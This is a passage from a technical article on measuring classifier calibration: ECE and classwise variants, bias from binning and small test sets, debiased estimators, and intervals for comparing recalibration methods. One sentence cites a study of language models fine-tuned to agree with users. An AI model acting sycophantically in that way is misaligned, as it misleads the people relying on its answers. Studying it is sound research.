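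The ranking changes because each method does well on the metric it resembles. Plain binning pools all classes and sets the confidence in each bin to the held-out accuracy there. ECE also compares confidence with accuracy in pooled bins, so if the bins coincide, the only remaining error is the difference between held-out and test accuracy. Suppose a model gives confidence 0.8 to 1,000 cat predictions, of which 900 are right, and to 1,000 dog predictions, of which 700 are right. Pooled accuracy is 0.8, so the ECE is zero and plain binning changes nothing. The class-conditional error is 0.10, and only per-class binning can remove it, by changing the confidence to 0.9 for cats and 0.7 for dogs.

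Per-class binning would also have an ECE of zero in this example, so the resemblance doesn't explain why the method raised ECE on ImageNet. The cause is probably the shortage of held-out images per class, which also hurt histogram binning on ImageNet in 2017. If only three images fall in a bin and all three are classified correctly, every later prediction in that bin gets a confidence of 1.0, and some of those predictions will be wrong.

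Similar caution applies to the large class-conditional errors on ImageNet (0.1561 and 0.1810). *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019) used artificial predictions with a known true error and found that ECE estimates become more biased as the number of classes grows and can be high even for calibrated models. Some of the error measured on ImageNet is therefore likely to be noise.

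### Fitting the temperature to each metric

If a method does well on the metric it resembles, then fitting a method to one metric should also help on related ones. Nixon and colleagues tested this with temperature scaling on a Wide ResNet. For each calibration metric, they chose the temperature that minimised that metric instead of log loss, then measured ordinary ECE. The table shows the mean ECE after fitting to the metrics that share each property. The first option in each row is the one ECE uses.

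| Property of the metric used for fitting | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-width / equal-mass bins | 0.0322 / 0.0480 | 0.0097 / 0.0175 |
| Top probability / all | 0.0377 / 0.0426 | 0.0129 / 0.0143 |
| Pooled / per class | 0.0213 / 0.0589 | 0.0126 / 0.0145 |
| No threshold / threshold | 0.0390 / 0.0412 | 0.0146 / 0.0126 |
| L1 / L2 norm | 0.0535 / 0.0267 | 0.0117 / 0.0155 |

The option that matches ECE gives the lower ECE in four of the five rows on each dataset. The exceptions are the norm on ImageNet, where L2 gives half the ECE, and the threshold on CIFAR-10. As a control, Nixon and colleagues also measured the CIFAR-10 results with a pooled L2 metric that uses equal-mass bins, and every option scored between 0.0033 and 0.0037. The differences in the last column may therefore reflect the properties of ECE more than the quality of the probabilities.

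### Eight methods under 32 metrics

The widest test ranked eight recalibration methods by all 32 metrics, again using a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. The table shows how five of the methods ranked under six of the metrics. Bootstrapped binning is histogram binning with repeated resampling of the data.

| Metric | Temperature | Per-class binning | Bootstrapped binning | Isotonic | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
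| ECE | 1 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| ECE with equal-mass bins | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Class-conditional ECE | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Class-conditional ECE, L2 norm | 3 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| SCE | 4 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| ACE | 3 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 7 |

Temperature scaling ranks first under only four of the 32 metrics: ECE and the three metrics most similar to it, which also use equal-width bins, top probabilities and pooled classes. Switching to equal-mass bins alone moves it from first place to fifth. Per-class binning falls from first place to last when only the norm changes from L1 to L2, perhaps because a few sparsely filled bins have very large gaps. Six of the eight methods, all but vector and matrix scaling, rank first under at least one metric.

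A researcher free to choose the metric could therefore present almost any of these methods as the best. However, these ranks come from one network on one dataset, and they don't show how large the gap is between first and fifth place. Fitting to a metric can also give a worse score on that metric. A temperature fitted to minimise ECE came third by ECE, behind the ordinary temperature fitted to log loss.

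### How far the metrics agree about models

Nixon and colleagues also compared how the metrics rank ten models by calibration. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two metrics give the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Averaged over metrics that share a property, the correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.62 on CIFAR-10, from 0.17 to 0.29 on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and from 0.11 to 0.35 on MNIST (handwritten digits).

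These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement. Each dataset had only ten models, all with the same architecture, so their true calibration may have differed very little, and sampling noise could easily reorder them. The correlation between two unrelated orderings of ten models has a standard deviation of about 0.33. Metrics may agree better over many different networks.

The paper recommends metrics that treat each class separately and use equal-mass bins and the L2 norm. Its results best support the use of equal-mass bins. When the number of bins varied from 10 to 50, the ranking of methods was more stable with equal-mass bins (mean correlation 0.59) than with equal-width bins (0.37). The evidence for L2 is weaker. L2 metrics agreed with one another more than L1 metrics did on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST but less on MNIST, and they were less stable when the number of bins changed. Agreement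 is also an imperfect guide to quality, since metrics with the same flaw can agree.

### Classwise ECE and Dirichlet calibration

In the same year Kull and colleagues proposed a metric they called classwise ECE, which has the same formula as SCE. They also proposed a method, Dirichlet calibration, that can correct each class differently. It takes the logarithms of a model's probabilities $q$, multiplies them by a matrix $W$, adds a vector of offsets $b$ and applies the softmax:

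$$\hat{q} = \text{softmax}(W \ln q + b)$$

The formula follows from assuming that, for examples of any one true class, the model's probability vectors have a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over positive numbers that add up to one. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each class. Temperature scaling is the special case in which $W$ has $1/T$ along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $b$ is zero. The off-diagonal entries can correct confusions between specific classes. For one network on SVHN, the fitted matrix raised the probability of class 2 whenever class 8 had a high probability, which removed 26 mistakes between the two.

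Temperature scaling can make top-label error low while leaving errors in the probabilities for individual classes. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, it cut ECE from 0.0451 to 0.0078, low enough that a statistical test at the 1% level could not rule out perfect top-label calibration. But the probabilities for classes 2 and 4 were wrong in opposite directions, and no single temperature can correct both. Dirichlet calibration cut the error for class 2 from 0.0098 to 0.0033.

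The next table compares the two methods on CIFAR-100, using the version of the Dirichlet method that penalises off-diagonal entries and offsets. The printed formula for classwise ECE divides by the number of classes, but the published values must be sums, because an average over 100 classes could not exceed 0.02. For each image, the probabilities and the true labels each add up to one, so the class errors can total at most 2.

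| Network | ECE, temperature | ECE, Dirichlet | Classwise ECE, temperature | Classwise ECE, Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained convolutional network | **0.014** | 0.021 | **0.227** | 0.240 |
| DenseNet-40 | **0.009** | 0.011 | 0.1866 | **0.1863** |
| LeNet-5 | **0.015** | 0.020 | 0.385 | **0.213** |
| ResNet-110 | **0.024** | 0.028 | 0.201 | **0.186** |
| ResNet-110, stochastic depth | **0.012** | 0.023 | 0.203 | **0.189** |
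| Wide ResNet-32 | **0.015** | 0.019 | 0.186 | **0.180** |

Temperature scaling has the lower ECE in all six comparisons but the higher classwise ECE in five of them, although the two methods are practically tied on DenseNet-40. Among five methods tested on all 14 networks, it has the lowest ECE on six networks but the lowest classwise ECE on only two. By average rank, it is second on ECE and fourth on classwise ECE. Vector scaling has the best average rank on both metrics, so changing the metric doesn't always change which method ranks first.

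The classwise margins on CIFAR-100 are 7% or less for every model except LeNet-5. In its review summary, NeurIPS (2019), which published the paper, called the results mixed and the differences between methods rather small.

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) also notes that temperature scaling does worse than vector scaling on per-class metrics, although its top-label calibration is better. On the Wide ResNet of Nixon and colleagues, however, temperature scaling beats vector scaling by SCE and ACE too. One network is little evidence against 14, but it shows that the result depends on more than the metric.

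Kull and colleagues found that the choice of metric mattered much less outside deep learning. They tested 11 types of classifier, such as decision trees and logistic regression, on 21 mostly small datasets with 3 to 15 classes. The first version of this experiment compared six methods and an uncalibrated baseline. ECE and classwise ECE put all seven in the same average order, with isotonic regression first, Dirichlet calibration second and temperature scaling fourth. In the final version, which compared eight methods, Dirichlet calibration came first by log loss and by how often it passed a statistical test of classwise calibration.

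### How near-zero probabilities dilute a classwise average

With many classes, nearly all the probabilities in a classwise metric are close to zero. For example, if an ImageNet network's confidence is 0.10 too high on every prediction, its ECE is 0.10. On a test set of 25,000 images, 25 per class, the network predicts "goldfish" for about 25 images, or 0.1% of the set, so these predictions add only $0.001 \times 0.10 = 0.0001$ to the goldfish error. The other 24,975 images have goldfish probabilities near zero and almost no calibration gap. The excess confidence in each predicted class is matched by a shortfall in the probabilities of the other classes, but even with that included, the classwise average is at most about 0.0002.

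Shrinking every method's error by the same factor would not change their ranking, but letting tiny probabilities count for as much as the ones people act on can. Suppose the network gives goldfish a probability of 0.0011 on images where the true rate is 0.0010. The gap is only 0.0001, but it applies to nearly all 25,000 images, so it adds as much to the goldfish error as being overconfident by 0.10 in every goldfish prediction.

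Equal-mass bins don't solve this. Fifteen of them would hold about 1,667 images each, so the 25 confident goldfish predictions would share a bin with more than 1,600 images that almost certainly show something else. *Multi-Class Uncertainty Calibration via Mutual Information Maximization-based Binning* (Patel, Beluch and colleagues, 2020) reports the same effect on CIFAR-100 when equal-mass bins were used to correct probabilities. Each class is absent from 99 of every 100 images, so most bin edges fell among the predictions for images without the class, and a single bin covered the whole range in which the network was unsure.

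A threshold removes most of the tiny probabilities. Lane reports that the paper introducing ACE recommends the metric in general, but with a threshold when there are more than 100 classes. The thresholded metric behaves more like ECE, because the top predictions make up much of what remains. The threshold also discards information about rare events, for which the difference between 0.01 and 0.001 may matter a lot.

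Papers also differ in whether they average or sum the class errors. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) sums them, under the name static calibration error, so its values for a problem with 100 classes would be 100 times those from the formula above.

### Which kind of calibration a decision needs

ECE favours plain binning and class-conditional ECE favours per-class binning, so no metric here is neutral between methods. The choice of metric has to depend on how people will use the probabilities.

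Top-label calibration is enough when the only decision is whether to accept the model's answer. A wildlife survey team might use a classifier to identify animals in photographs and send every prediction with confidence below 0.9 to an expert. If all mistakes are equally serious, the team only needs to know how often predictions at each confidence level are right. *RCProb* (2026), which extracts readable rules from collections of decision trees, follows this reasoning in treating ECE as the more direct measure of the confidence shown with a rule and classwise ECE as an additional check.

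Pooling predictions across classes can still hide miscalibration within a class. Suppose the classifier makes 1,000 predictions with confidence 0.9, of which 960 are "deer" and 40 are "lynx". If 880 of the deer predictions and 20 of the lynx predictions are right, overall accuracy is exactly 90%, but only half of the lynx predictions are right. Gupta and Ramdas, in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, therefore argue for requiring calibration within each predicted class. They call this stricter condition "top-label calibration" and the pooled version "confidence calibration". Their method, histogram binning within each predicted class, had lower error than temperature scaling by the stricter measure on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, as expected from its similarity to that measure.

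Classwise calibration matters when a decision depends on one class that may not be the top prediction. Kumar and colleagues describe a patient with a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of other conditions. If a doctor orders a biopsy whenever the probability of aggressive cancer exceeds 5%, that probability has to be right, but top-label ECE doesn't measure whether it is.

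Even for a yes-or-no condition, a single overall calibration error can hide poor calibration on the class that matters. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) examined models that predict clinical conditions and found much higher calibration error for the positive class than for the negative class with 5, 15, 20 and 50 bins.

Full calibration matters when the best action depends on several probabilities at once. Suppose an antibiotic gives 3 units of benefit to a patient with pneumonia but does 4 units of harm to one with tuberculosis, because it masks the disease. The doctor should prescribe it when $3 \times P(\text{pneumonia}) - 4 \times P(\text{tuberculosis})$ is positive. The table applies this rule to the 400 patients from the earlier example, whose predicted probabilities were perfectly calibrated for the top label and for each class.

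| Probabilities (influenza, pneumonia, tuberculosis) | Predicted benefit per patient | Actual benefit per patient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | +0.1 | −0.6 |

The doctor makes the wrong choice for three of the four groups, although both ECE and classwise ECE are zero. Silva Filho and colleagues note that classwise ECE misses such relations between classes. Testing full calibration directly is rarely practical, but for a known decision one can group patients by predicted benefit and compare the prediction with the benefit that followed in each group. This simpler check requires bins along only one dimension, however many diseases there are.

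## How binning and sample size distort the estimate

Binning and finite test sets distort the estimate in opposite directions, whichever kind of calibration a researcher measures. Averaging within a bin lets errors cancel, which makes ECE too low. With a finite test set, each bin's accuracy also varies by chance, and this variation looks like miscalibration and pushes ECE too high. Which effect is larger depends on the number of bins, the number of test examples and the model's true calibration error, so ECE can be too low for one method and too high for another on the same test set.

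### Errors that cancel inside a bin

In the earlier example of 100 predictions, ECE was 0.05 with two bins but 0 with one, because one group's overconfidence cancelled the other's underconfidence in the single bin.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited test data, binning can hide error but never add any. At each confidence value inside a bin, let $d$ be the accuracy minus the confidence. The true error averages the size of $d$, while the binned error averages $d$ first and takes the size afterwards:

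$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[d \mid \text{bin}]\,\right| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,|d|\, \mid \text{bin}\,\big]$$

This follows from Jensen's inequality, under which a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. The absolute value and the square are both convex, so the result holds for squared gaps too. It holds in each bin and therefore for the weighted sum. By the same argument, splitting a bin can raise the binned error but cannot lower it.

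Binning can hide a very large error. For any bins fixed in advance, Kumar and colleagues construct a case with a binned error of 0 and a true error of at least 0.49. Suppose a model's outputs all lie between 0.49 and 0.51, inside one bin, and the event always happens when the output is below 0.50 and never when it is above. Mean confidence and observed frequency are both 0.5, so the binned error is 0, even though every probability is wrong by about 0.5. No trained network behaves like this, but the example shows that a binned error limits the true error only if we assume that accuracy changes fairly smoothly with confidence.

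*Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) notes that convolutional networks for image classification put most of their predictions into one or two of 15 equal-width bins, and reports that expected calibration error (ECE) came out too low for some of the networks and datasets it tested.

Kumar and colleagues looked for the same effect in VGG16, an older convolutional network with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet. They used 20,000 images to fit Platt scaling to the top-label confidence, 5,000 to set equal-mass bins and 25,000 to measure the error as a root-mean-square gap. The measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. ECE on ImageNet also rose with the number of bins, for both equal-mass and equal-width bins. The ECE results on CIFAR-10 were inconclusive, because the test had only 8,000 images and the network, at 93.1% accuracy, had little error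 to measure.

Their remedy, the scaling-binning calibrator, makes the corrected model output only a limited number of distinct values. If all predictions in a bin have exactly the same confidence, nothing can cancel. Histogram binning already has this property, but each of its outputs is an average of labels that are 0 or 1, which is unreliable when a bin holds few examples. Scaling-binning splits the held-out data into three parts:

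1. Fit a smooth function, such as Platt scaling, to the first part.
2. Use the second part to choose bins that hold equal numbers of the function's outputs.
3. In each bin, output the mean of the function's values on the third part.

The function's values within a bin are close together, so a few examples are enough to estimate their mean. For $B$ distinct outputs and a calibration error of $\epsilon$, scaling-binning needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2 + B$ examples, while histogram binning needs on the order of $B/\epsilon^2$. With $B = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, that is 2,600 examples for scaling-binning and 250,000 for histogram binning. The formulas leave out constants and logarithms, so these numbers are useful only for comparing the two methods.

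With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for fitting and 100 bins per class, scaling-binning had 35% less per-class calibration error than histogram binning. On ImageNet, its top-label calibration error was five times lower than histogram binning's. These results don't show that scaling-binning beats temperature scaling, because binning cannot measure temperature scaling's true calibration error. Scaling-binning also merges nearby confidences, which discards the distinctions between them and can raise the Brier score, although Kumar and colleagues prove that the increase is small when there are many bins.

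### Chance gaps that ECE counts as error

Now take a perfectly calibrated model and a bin of $b$ predictions, all with confidence $p$. Each is right with probability $p$, so the bin's accuracy has mean $p$ and standard deviation $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)/b}$. Unless the bin is small or $p$ is very close to 1, the gap $g$ between accuracy and confidence roughly follows a normal distribution centred on zero. ECE takes its absolute value, whose average is

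$$\mathbb{E}|g| = 2\int_0^\infty \frac{x}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}\,dx = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} = \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi b}}.$$

With $M$ equal-mass bins and $n$ test examples, each bin holds $b = n/M$ examples. For 15 bins and an accuracy of 0.8 in each, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of 3.2 percentage points on 1,500 examples and 1.0 on 15,000. On about 95% of test sets, its ECE would fall between 2.0 and 4.4 points with 1,500 examples and between 0.6 and 1.4 with 15,000.

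Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this effect folding, because the absolute value folds the negative half of the distribution onto the positive half. Folding matters less when the true gap is large, since chance then rarely reverses its sign. For a true gap of size $e$, the expected measured gap is

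$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-e^2/2\sigma^2} + e\left[2\Phi\!\left(\frac{e}{\sigma}\right) - 1\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The table applies this formula to 15 equal-mass bins with an accuracy of 0.8 in each.

| True gap in every bin (points) | Expected ECE, 1,500 examples | Expected ECE, 15,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
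| 1 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

With 1,500 examples, a model that is off by 3 points everywhere scores less than one point worse than a perfectly calibrated model. Subtracting a fixed 3.2 points from every score would not help, because the score exceeds the true error by 3.2 points for the perfectly calibrated model and by almost nothing for the worst one.

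Sadatsafavi and colleagues show the effect of sample size in data from GUSTO-I, a large trial of heart attack treatments. They fitted a model to 8,830 patients to predict death within 30 days, then tested it on samples of different sizes, using a version of ECE based on a smooth curve instead of bins. The average error was 13.0 per thousand on samples of 500 patients and 4.4 per thousand on samples of 32,000. A perfectly calibrated model would have scored about 12.0 per thousand on samples of 500. They point out that in a fairness audit, a model that is equally well calibrated for two groups of patients will therefore tend to look less well calibrated for the smaller group.

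Folding can reverse the ranking of models. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) describes an experiment by Gruber and Buettner (2022) with three artificial models, one perfectly calibrated, one mediocre and one poor. On small samples, the perfectly calibrated model could have a higher measured error than the mediocre one.

### What this means for common test sets

The next table gives the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model for test sets of typical sizes, again with 15 equal-mass bins.

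| Test examples | Example of a test set this size | Accuracy 0.8 | Accuracy 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Small language-model evaluation | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| 1,821 | Stanford Sentiment Treebank, two classes | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 7,528 | 20 News | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 25,000 | Half of ImageNet's validation images | 0.8 | 0.4 |

These figures are upper estimates because they assume the same accuracy in every bin. In practice, the predictions in some bins are nearly always right, so those bins add little noise. If half the bins had an accuracy of 0.62 and half 0.98, overall accuracy would still be 0.8, but the expected ECE on 1,500 examples would be 2.5 points instead of 3.2. The same figures are also a rough upper limit for equal-width bins.

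Several close results from the 2017 comparison fall within this range. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, with 72% accuracy, a perfectly calibrated network could be expected to score up to 1.4 points. Temperature scaling scored 1.26 and vector scaling 1.32, so these scores are no reason to prefer either method. On Reuters, with about 97% accuracy, the limit for a perfectly calibrated network is 1.1 points. The uncorrected network scored 0.85, which fits the suggestion by Guo and colleagues that it needed no correction. Noise cannot explain the larger errors, such as the 16.53 points of the uncalibrated ResNet-110 or the 1.86 points that remained after temperature scaling on ImageNet, where the limit is 0.8.

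Text evaluations are often smaller. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests language models trained to agree with users on 1,000 items. It sets the number of bins by Sturges' rule, $\log_2 n + 1$ rounded up, which gives 11. At an accuracy of 0.8, a perfectly calibrated model could still have an expected ECE of up to 3.3 points, so a difference of a point or two between models on such a test is very weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

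A simple precaution is to report the score expected of a perfectly calibrated model beside the measured one. *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026), a paper on inferring the settings of scientific simulators from their output, plots this baseline. In a test on 500 cases, ECE fell from 0.074 to 0.023 as the training data grew, and 0.023 was close to the baseline. The paper warns that the normal approximation used for the baseline can make it too low when the test set is very small.

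### Choosing the number of bins

More bins reduce cancellation but increase noise. A bin with $b$ of the $n$ predictions has weight $b/n$, and its gap has chance variance $p(1-p)/b$. When gaps are squared, each bin therefore adds noise of $p(1-p)/n$ however few predictions it holds, so the total noise rises in proportion to the number of bins. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) derives a lower bound that grows in the same way for a perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread predictions.

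This complicates the VGG16 result. Suppose $p(1-p)$ averaged 0.15 over the 25,000 images. If the root-mean-square error was 0.020 with 15 bins, noise would raise it to 0.030 with 100 bins and 0.039 with 200, even if the finer bins exposed no new miscalibration. Kumar and colleagues do not mention subtracting noise in describing this test. Their theorem still holds, but the doubling is weaker evidence of calibration error hidden by coarse bins.

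*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) puts both errors into one bound. For equal-width bins, the total bias is at most

$$\frac{1+L}{B} + \sqrt{\frac{2B\log 2}{n}},$$

where $B$ is the number of bins and $L$ limits how steeply accuracy can change with confidence. The first term covers cancellation and the second covers noise. The sum is smallest when $B$ grows as the cube root of $n$, so a test set ten times as large justifies only about twice as many bins. At that setting the bound itself shrinks as $1/n^{1/3}$, which means that halving it takes eight times the data. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) reaches a similar trade-off for tests of whether a model is calibrated at all: once the bins are fine enough to resolve the miscalibration, doubling their number weakens the signal relative to the noise by a factor of about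 1.4.

Neither result gives the number of bins to use for a particular test set, because $L$ is unknown. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, propose choosing it by cross-validation. They prove that computing ECE amounts to fitting a function to the test labels by least squares, with a line of slope 1 in each bin, and then averaging that function's distance from the diagonal. The number of bins is therefore a setting of the fitted model. One fits the lines on part of the test set with 5, 10, 15 or more bins and keeps the number of bins whose fit best predicts the labels in the rest.

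Even with more data, ECE can still depend on the choice of bins if a model uses only a few confidence values. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), GPT-5.2 was asked to state its confidence on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and most of the values it gave were round numbers such as 90, 95 and 100. ECE changed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins, because moving a bin edge past one of these numbers puts many answers in a different bin. Some newer estimators, such as *V-ECE* (2026), don't use bins.

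### Measuring the bias by simulation

Nobody knows the true calibration error on real data, so we can't tell how far off an estimate is. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, solved this by building artificial models that resemble real ones. They started from the published outputs of ten image networks, four each on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and two on ImageNet.

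1. Fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, to a network's top-label confidences, and fit a second smooth curve for accuracy as a function of confidence.
2. Treat the two curves as the truth and calculate the true calibration error from them.
3. Draw $n$ confidences from the first curve, mark each prediction right or wrong with the probability given by the second, and apply each estimator to the result.
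4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The average estimate minus the true error is the bias.

They measured root-mean-square gaps throughout, using 15 bins for the ordinary estimator. To simulate perfect calibration, they kept the realistic confidences and set accuracy equal to confidence. The ordinary estimate was most biased in this case, and could still be off by 2 percentage points with 5,000 examples. With 200 examples, a measured error of 12% could come from a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidences were distributed.

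In the realistic simulations, every binned estimator was less biased with equal-mass bins than with equal-width bins. The squared-gap calculation suggests this is because a sparse bin adds as much noise as it would if it were full. On CIFAR, equal-width binning creates sparse bins by putting most predictions into the top bin and leaving a few uncertain ones in the others.

Roelofs and colleagues also found that, with a 5% false alarm rate, detecting a true calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 examples. With fewer than 500, they could reliably detect only errors above 10%. These figures come from evenly spread confidences, so they are only a guide for networks whose confidence is nearly always high. Still, text benchmarks with one or two thousand items may be too small to detect an error of 2%.

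### Does the bias change which method wins?

Roelofs and colleagues chose among histogram binning, isotonic regression and temperature scaling for each of the ten networks. Choosing by ordinary ECE gave the same method as their reference for 3 networks, about as many as choosing at random would. Choosing by their own estimator, the monotonic sweep, gave the same method as the reference for 7.

The weak point is the reference, which is itself an estimate because the true error of a real network's recalibrated outputs is unknown. It was calculated by fitting several families of smooth curves to the data, keeping the curve that best balanced fit and simplicity, and integrating its distance from the diagonal. In all of these curves, accuracy never falls as confidence rises. The monotonic sweep makes the same assumption, which may give it an advantage when methods are judged against this reference.

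The curves also fit imperfectly. For the uncalibrated ResNet-152 on ImageNet, the ordinary estimate was 6.85% on the real outputs but averaged 9.26% on data simulated from the fitted curves. For DenseNet-40 on CIFAR-100, it was 23.12% on the real outputs and averaged 19.69% on the simulated data. These gaps of two or three points are larger than many of the differences between recalibration methods.

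The experiment also covered only ten networks. The sweep matched the reference on every network where ordinary ECE did, and on four more. If the two estimators were equally good, a four-to-nil split in either direction would happen one time in eight. Neither estimator matched the reference on the two ImageNet networks. The experiment makes it plausible that bias in ECE has changed published rankings, but it doesn't establish how often.

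Kängsepp and colleagues built a better reference from CIFAR-5m, a collection of millions of generated images that resemble CIFAR-10. They estimated the true relation between confidence and accuracy from a million images kept out of the test, which was enough data to avoid assuming a shape for the curve. They found that fitting isotonic regression, Platt scaling or a related method to the test set usually came closer to this estimate than an ordinary reliability diagram did.

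### The debiased and monotonic-sweep estimators

The debiased estimator comes from weather forecasting, where Bröcker and, separately, Ferro and Fricker published versions in 2012. It rests on the fact that chance adds a known amount to a squared gap. On average, a measured squared gap equals the true squared gap plus $p(1-p)/b$. The data supply an estimate of that excess, so the estimator subtracts it in every bin:

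$$(\text{conf} - \text{acc})^2 - \frac{\text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc})}{b-1}$$

Suppose a bin of 100 predictions has a mean confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.85. The squared gap is 0.0025 and the correction is $0.85 \times 0.15 / 99 = 0.0013$, which leaves 0.0012. The estimated gap shrinks from 5 points to about 3.5. The result is negative in some bins, which is necessary for the errors to average out over all bins. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed grows with the square root of the number of bins for this estimator, and linearly with the number of bins for the uncorrected version.

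Absolute gaps have no such simple formula, so Kumar and colleagues correct ECE by simulation. They treat each bin's observed accuracy as the truth, draw new accuracies around it, and subtract the resulting increase in the average absolute gap from the measured ECE. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the corrected estimates from small samples were much closer than the uncorrected ones to the value on the full evaluation set, especially with 100 bins. Both values used the same bins, so the test shows that the correction removes noise but does not measure cancellation within bins.

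The correction is too small when a model is nearly calibrated. Chance inflates even a perfect model's observed gaps, and the simulation is run as if those gaps were real. Folding has less effect on real gaps, so the simulation underestimates the inflation. Sadatsafavi and colleagues shrink all the observed gaps by a single factor between 0 and 1, chosen so that the shrunken gaps plus noise would reproduce the measured average. In simulations of a perfectly calibrated model, with one common way of smoothing the curve, the raw error averaged 24.5 per thousand. The older type of correction reduced it to 13.9 and the shrinking factor reduced it to 8.3. For miscalibrated models the factor sometimes corrected too much, and its estimates missed the true error by an average of 12.4 per thousand, barely less than the 12.7 for the raw estimates.

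The monotonic sweep adapts the number of bins. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds one at a time until accuracy falls from one bin to the next, then goes back to the previous number. The reasoning is that accuracy should rise with confidence in any sensibly trained classifier, so a fall is a sign that the bins have become small enough for noise to dominate. But if a network really is less accurate at 0.8 confidence than at 0.7, the sweep will stop early and average out the dip.

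Which estimator is better depends on how miscalibrated the model is. In the simulations based on real networks, which were mostly far from calibrated, the sweep had an average bias of 0.35 points and the debiased estimator 0.50, both with equal-mass bins. For perfectly calibrated models, the debiased estimator was clearly better, because four or fewer bins worked best and the sweep used too many. The debiased estimator is therefore better suited to comparing post-hoc methods, since models are usually close to calibrated after correction, while the sweep is better suited to measuring how miscalibrated an uncorrected network is.

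### Confidence intervals for a difference between methods

Most papers that give a margin of error for ECE use the bootstrap, which recomputes the score on many random resamples of the test set. This works badly when ECE is near zero. The observed accuracies already contain noise, and resampling adds more. Because ECE uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, both rounds of noise tend to raise the score. Sadatsafavi and colleagues point out that the interval therefore shifts upwards and can never contain zero, even for a perfect model. They suggest correcting for bias within every resample, but nobody has yet tested how often the corrected intervals contain the true value.

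Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error*, derive an interval for the root-mean-square error from the debiased estimator. Their formula handles calibrated and miscalibrated models separately because the estimate behaves differently in the two cases. In simulations with 100 examples, their 90% intervals contained the true error about as often as they should, while bootstrap intervals contained it far too rarely for models with small errors. The two methods also led to different conclusions about a model that detects Alzheimer's disease. The bootstrap interval of 2.97% to 11.30% implies miscalibration, while the new interval of 0 to 8.27% is compatible with perfect calibration.

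They also compared DenseNet-40 networks on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling had an error interval of 4.26% to 5.99%, and a network trained with focal loss, which gives less weight to easy examples, had one of 6.80% to 8.43%. These intervals do not overlap, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. A third network, trained with a penalty on miscalibration, had an interval of 4.63% to 6.38%. This overlaps with temperature scaling's interval, but that doesn't show that the two methods are equally good, because separate intervals don't account for both methods being tested on the same images.

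To get an interval for the difference between two methods, one draws test examples with replacement, keeps both methods' predictions for each example, and subtracts one method's debiased squared error from the other's. The interval is the middle 95% of the differences over a thousand or more such resamples. A resample with unusually many hard images affects both scores, so its effect mostly cancels in the difference. Squared errors suit this better than ECE because noise adds roughly the same amount to both methods' squared errors, whereas taking absolute values inflates the better method's ECE more and makes the difference look too small. To include variation from the held-out data as well, one has to refit both methods on resampled held-out examples each time.

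Some pairs of methods can be compared more easily, without bins. If both corrections are one-to-one functions of the same original confidence, they have the same refinement error, so the difference between their Brier scores equals the difference between their squared calibration errors. Kumar and colleagues use this fact in their proofs. A Brier score is an average over examples, so the usual margin of error for a mean applies to the per-example differences. Histogram binning and isotonic regression merge confidences, so with these methods the difference in Brier scores also includes any loss of refinement.

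Suppose a group of predictions is right 80% of the time, and one method gives them a confidence of 0.80 while another gives them 0.83. The methods' Brier scores differ by 0.0009 on average. With 1,500 predictions, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about ±0.0012, which is too wide to show which method is better. A test with 15,000 predictions can show this because the margin shrinks to ±0.0004.

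## Why tiny changes in predictions can change the error

The previous section used the true calibration error as the standard for judging how accurate ECE is. But the true calibration error is also flawed, because it can jump from zero to almost one half when a model's predictions change by 0.01, even if the change makes the model more useful.

### A model with two inputs

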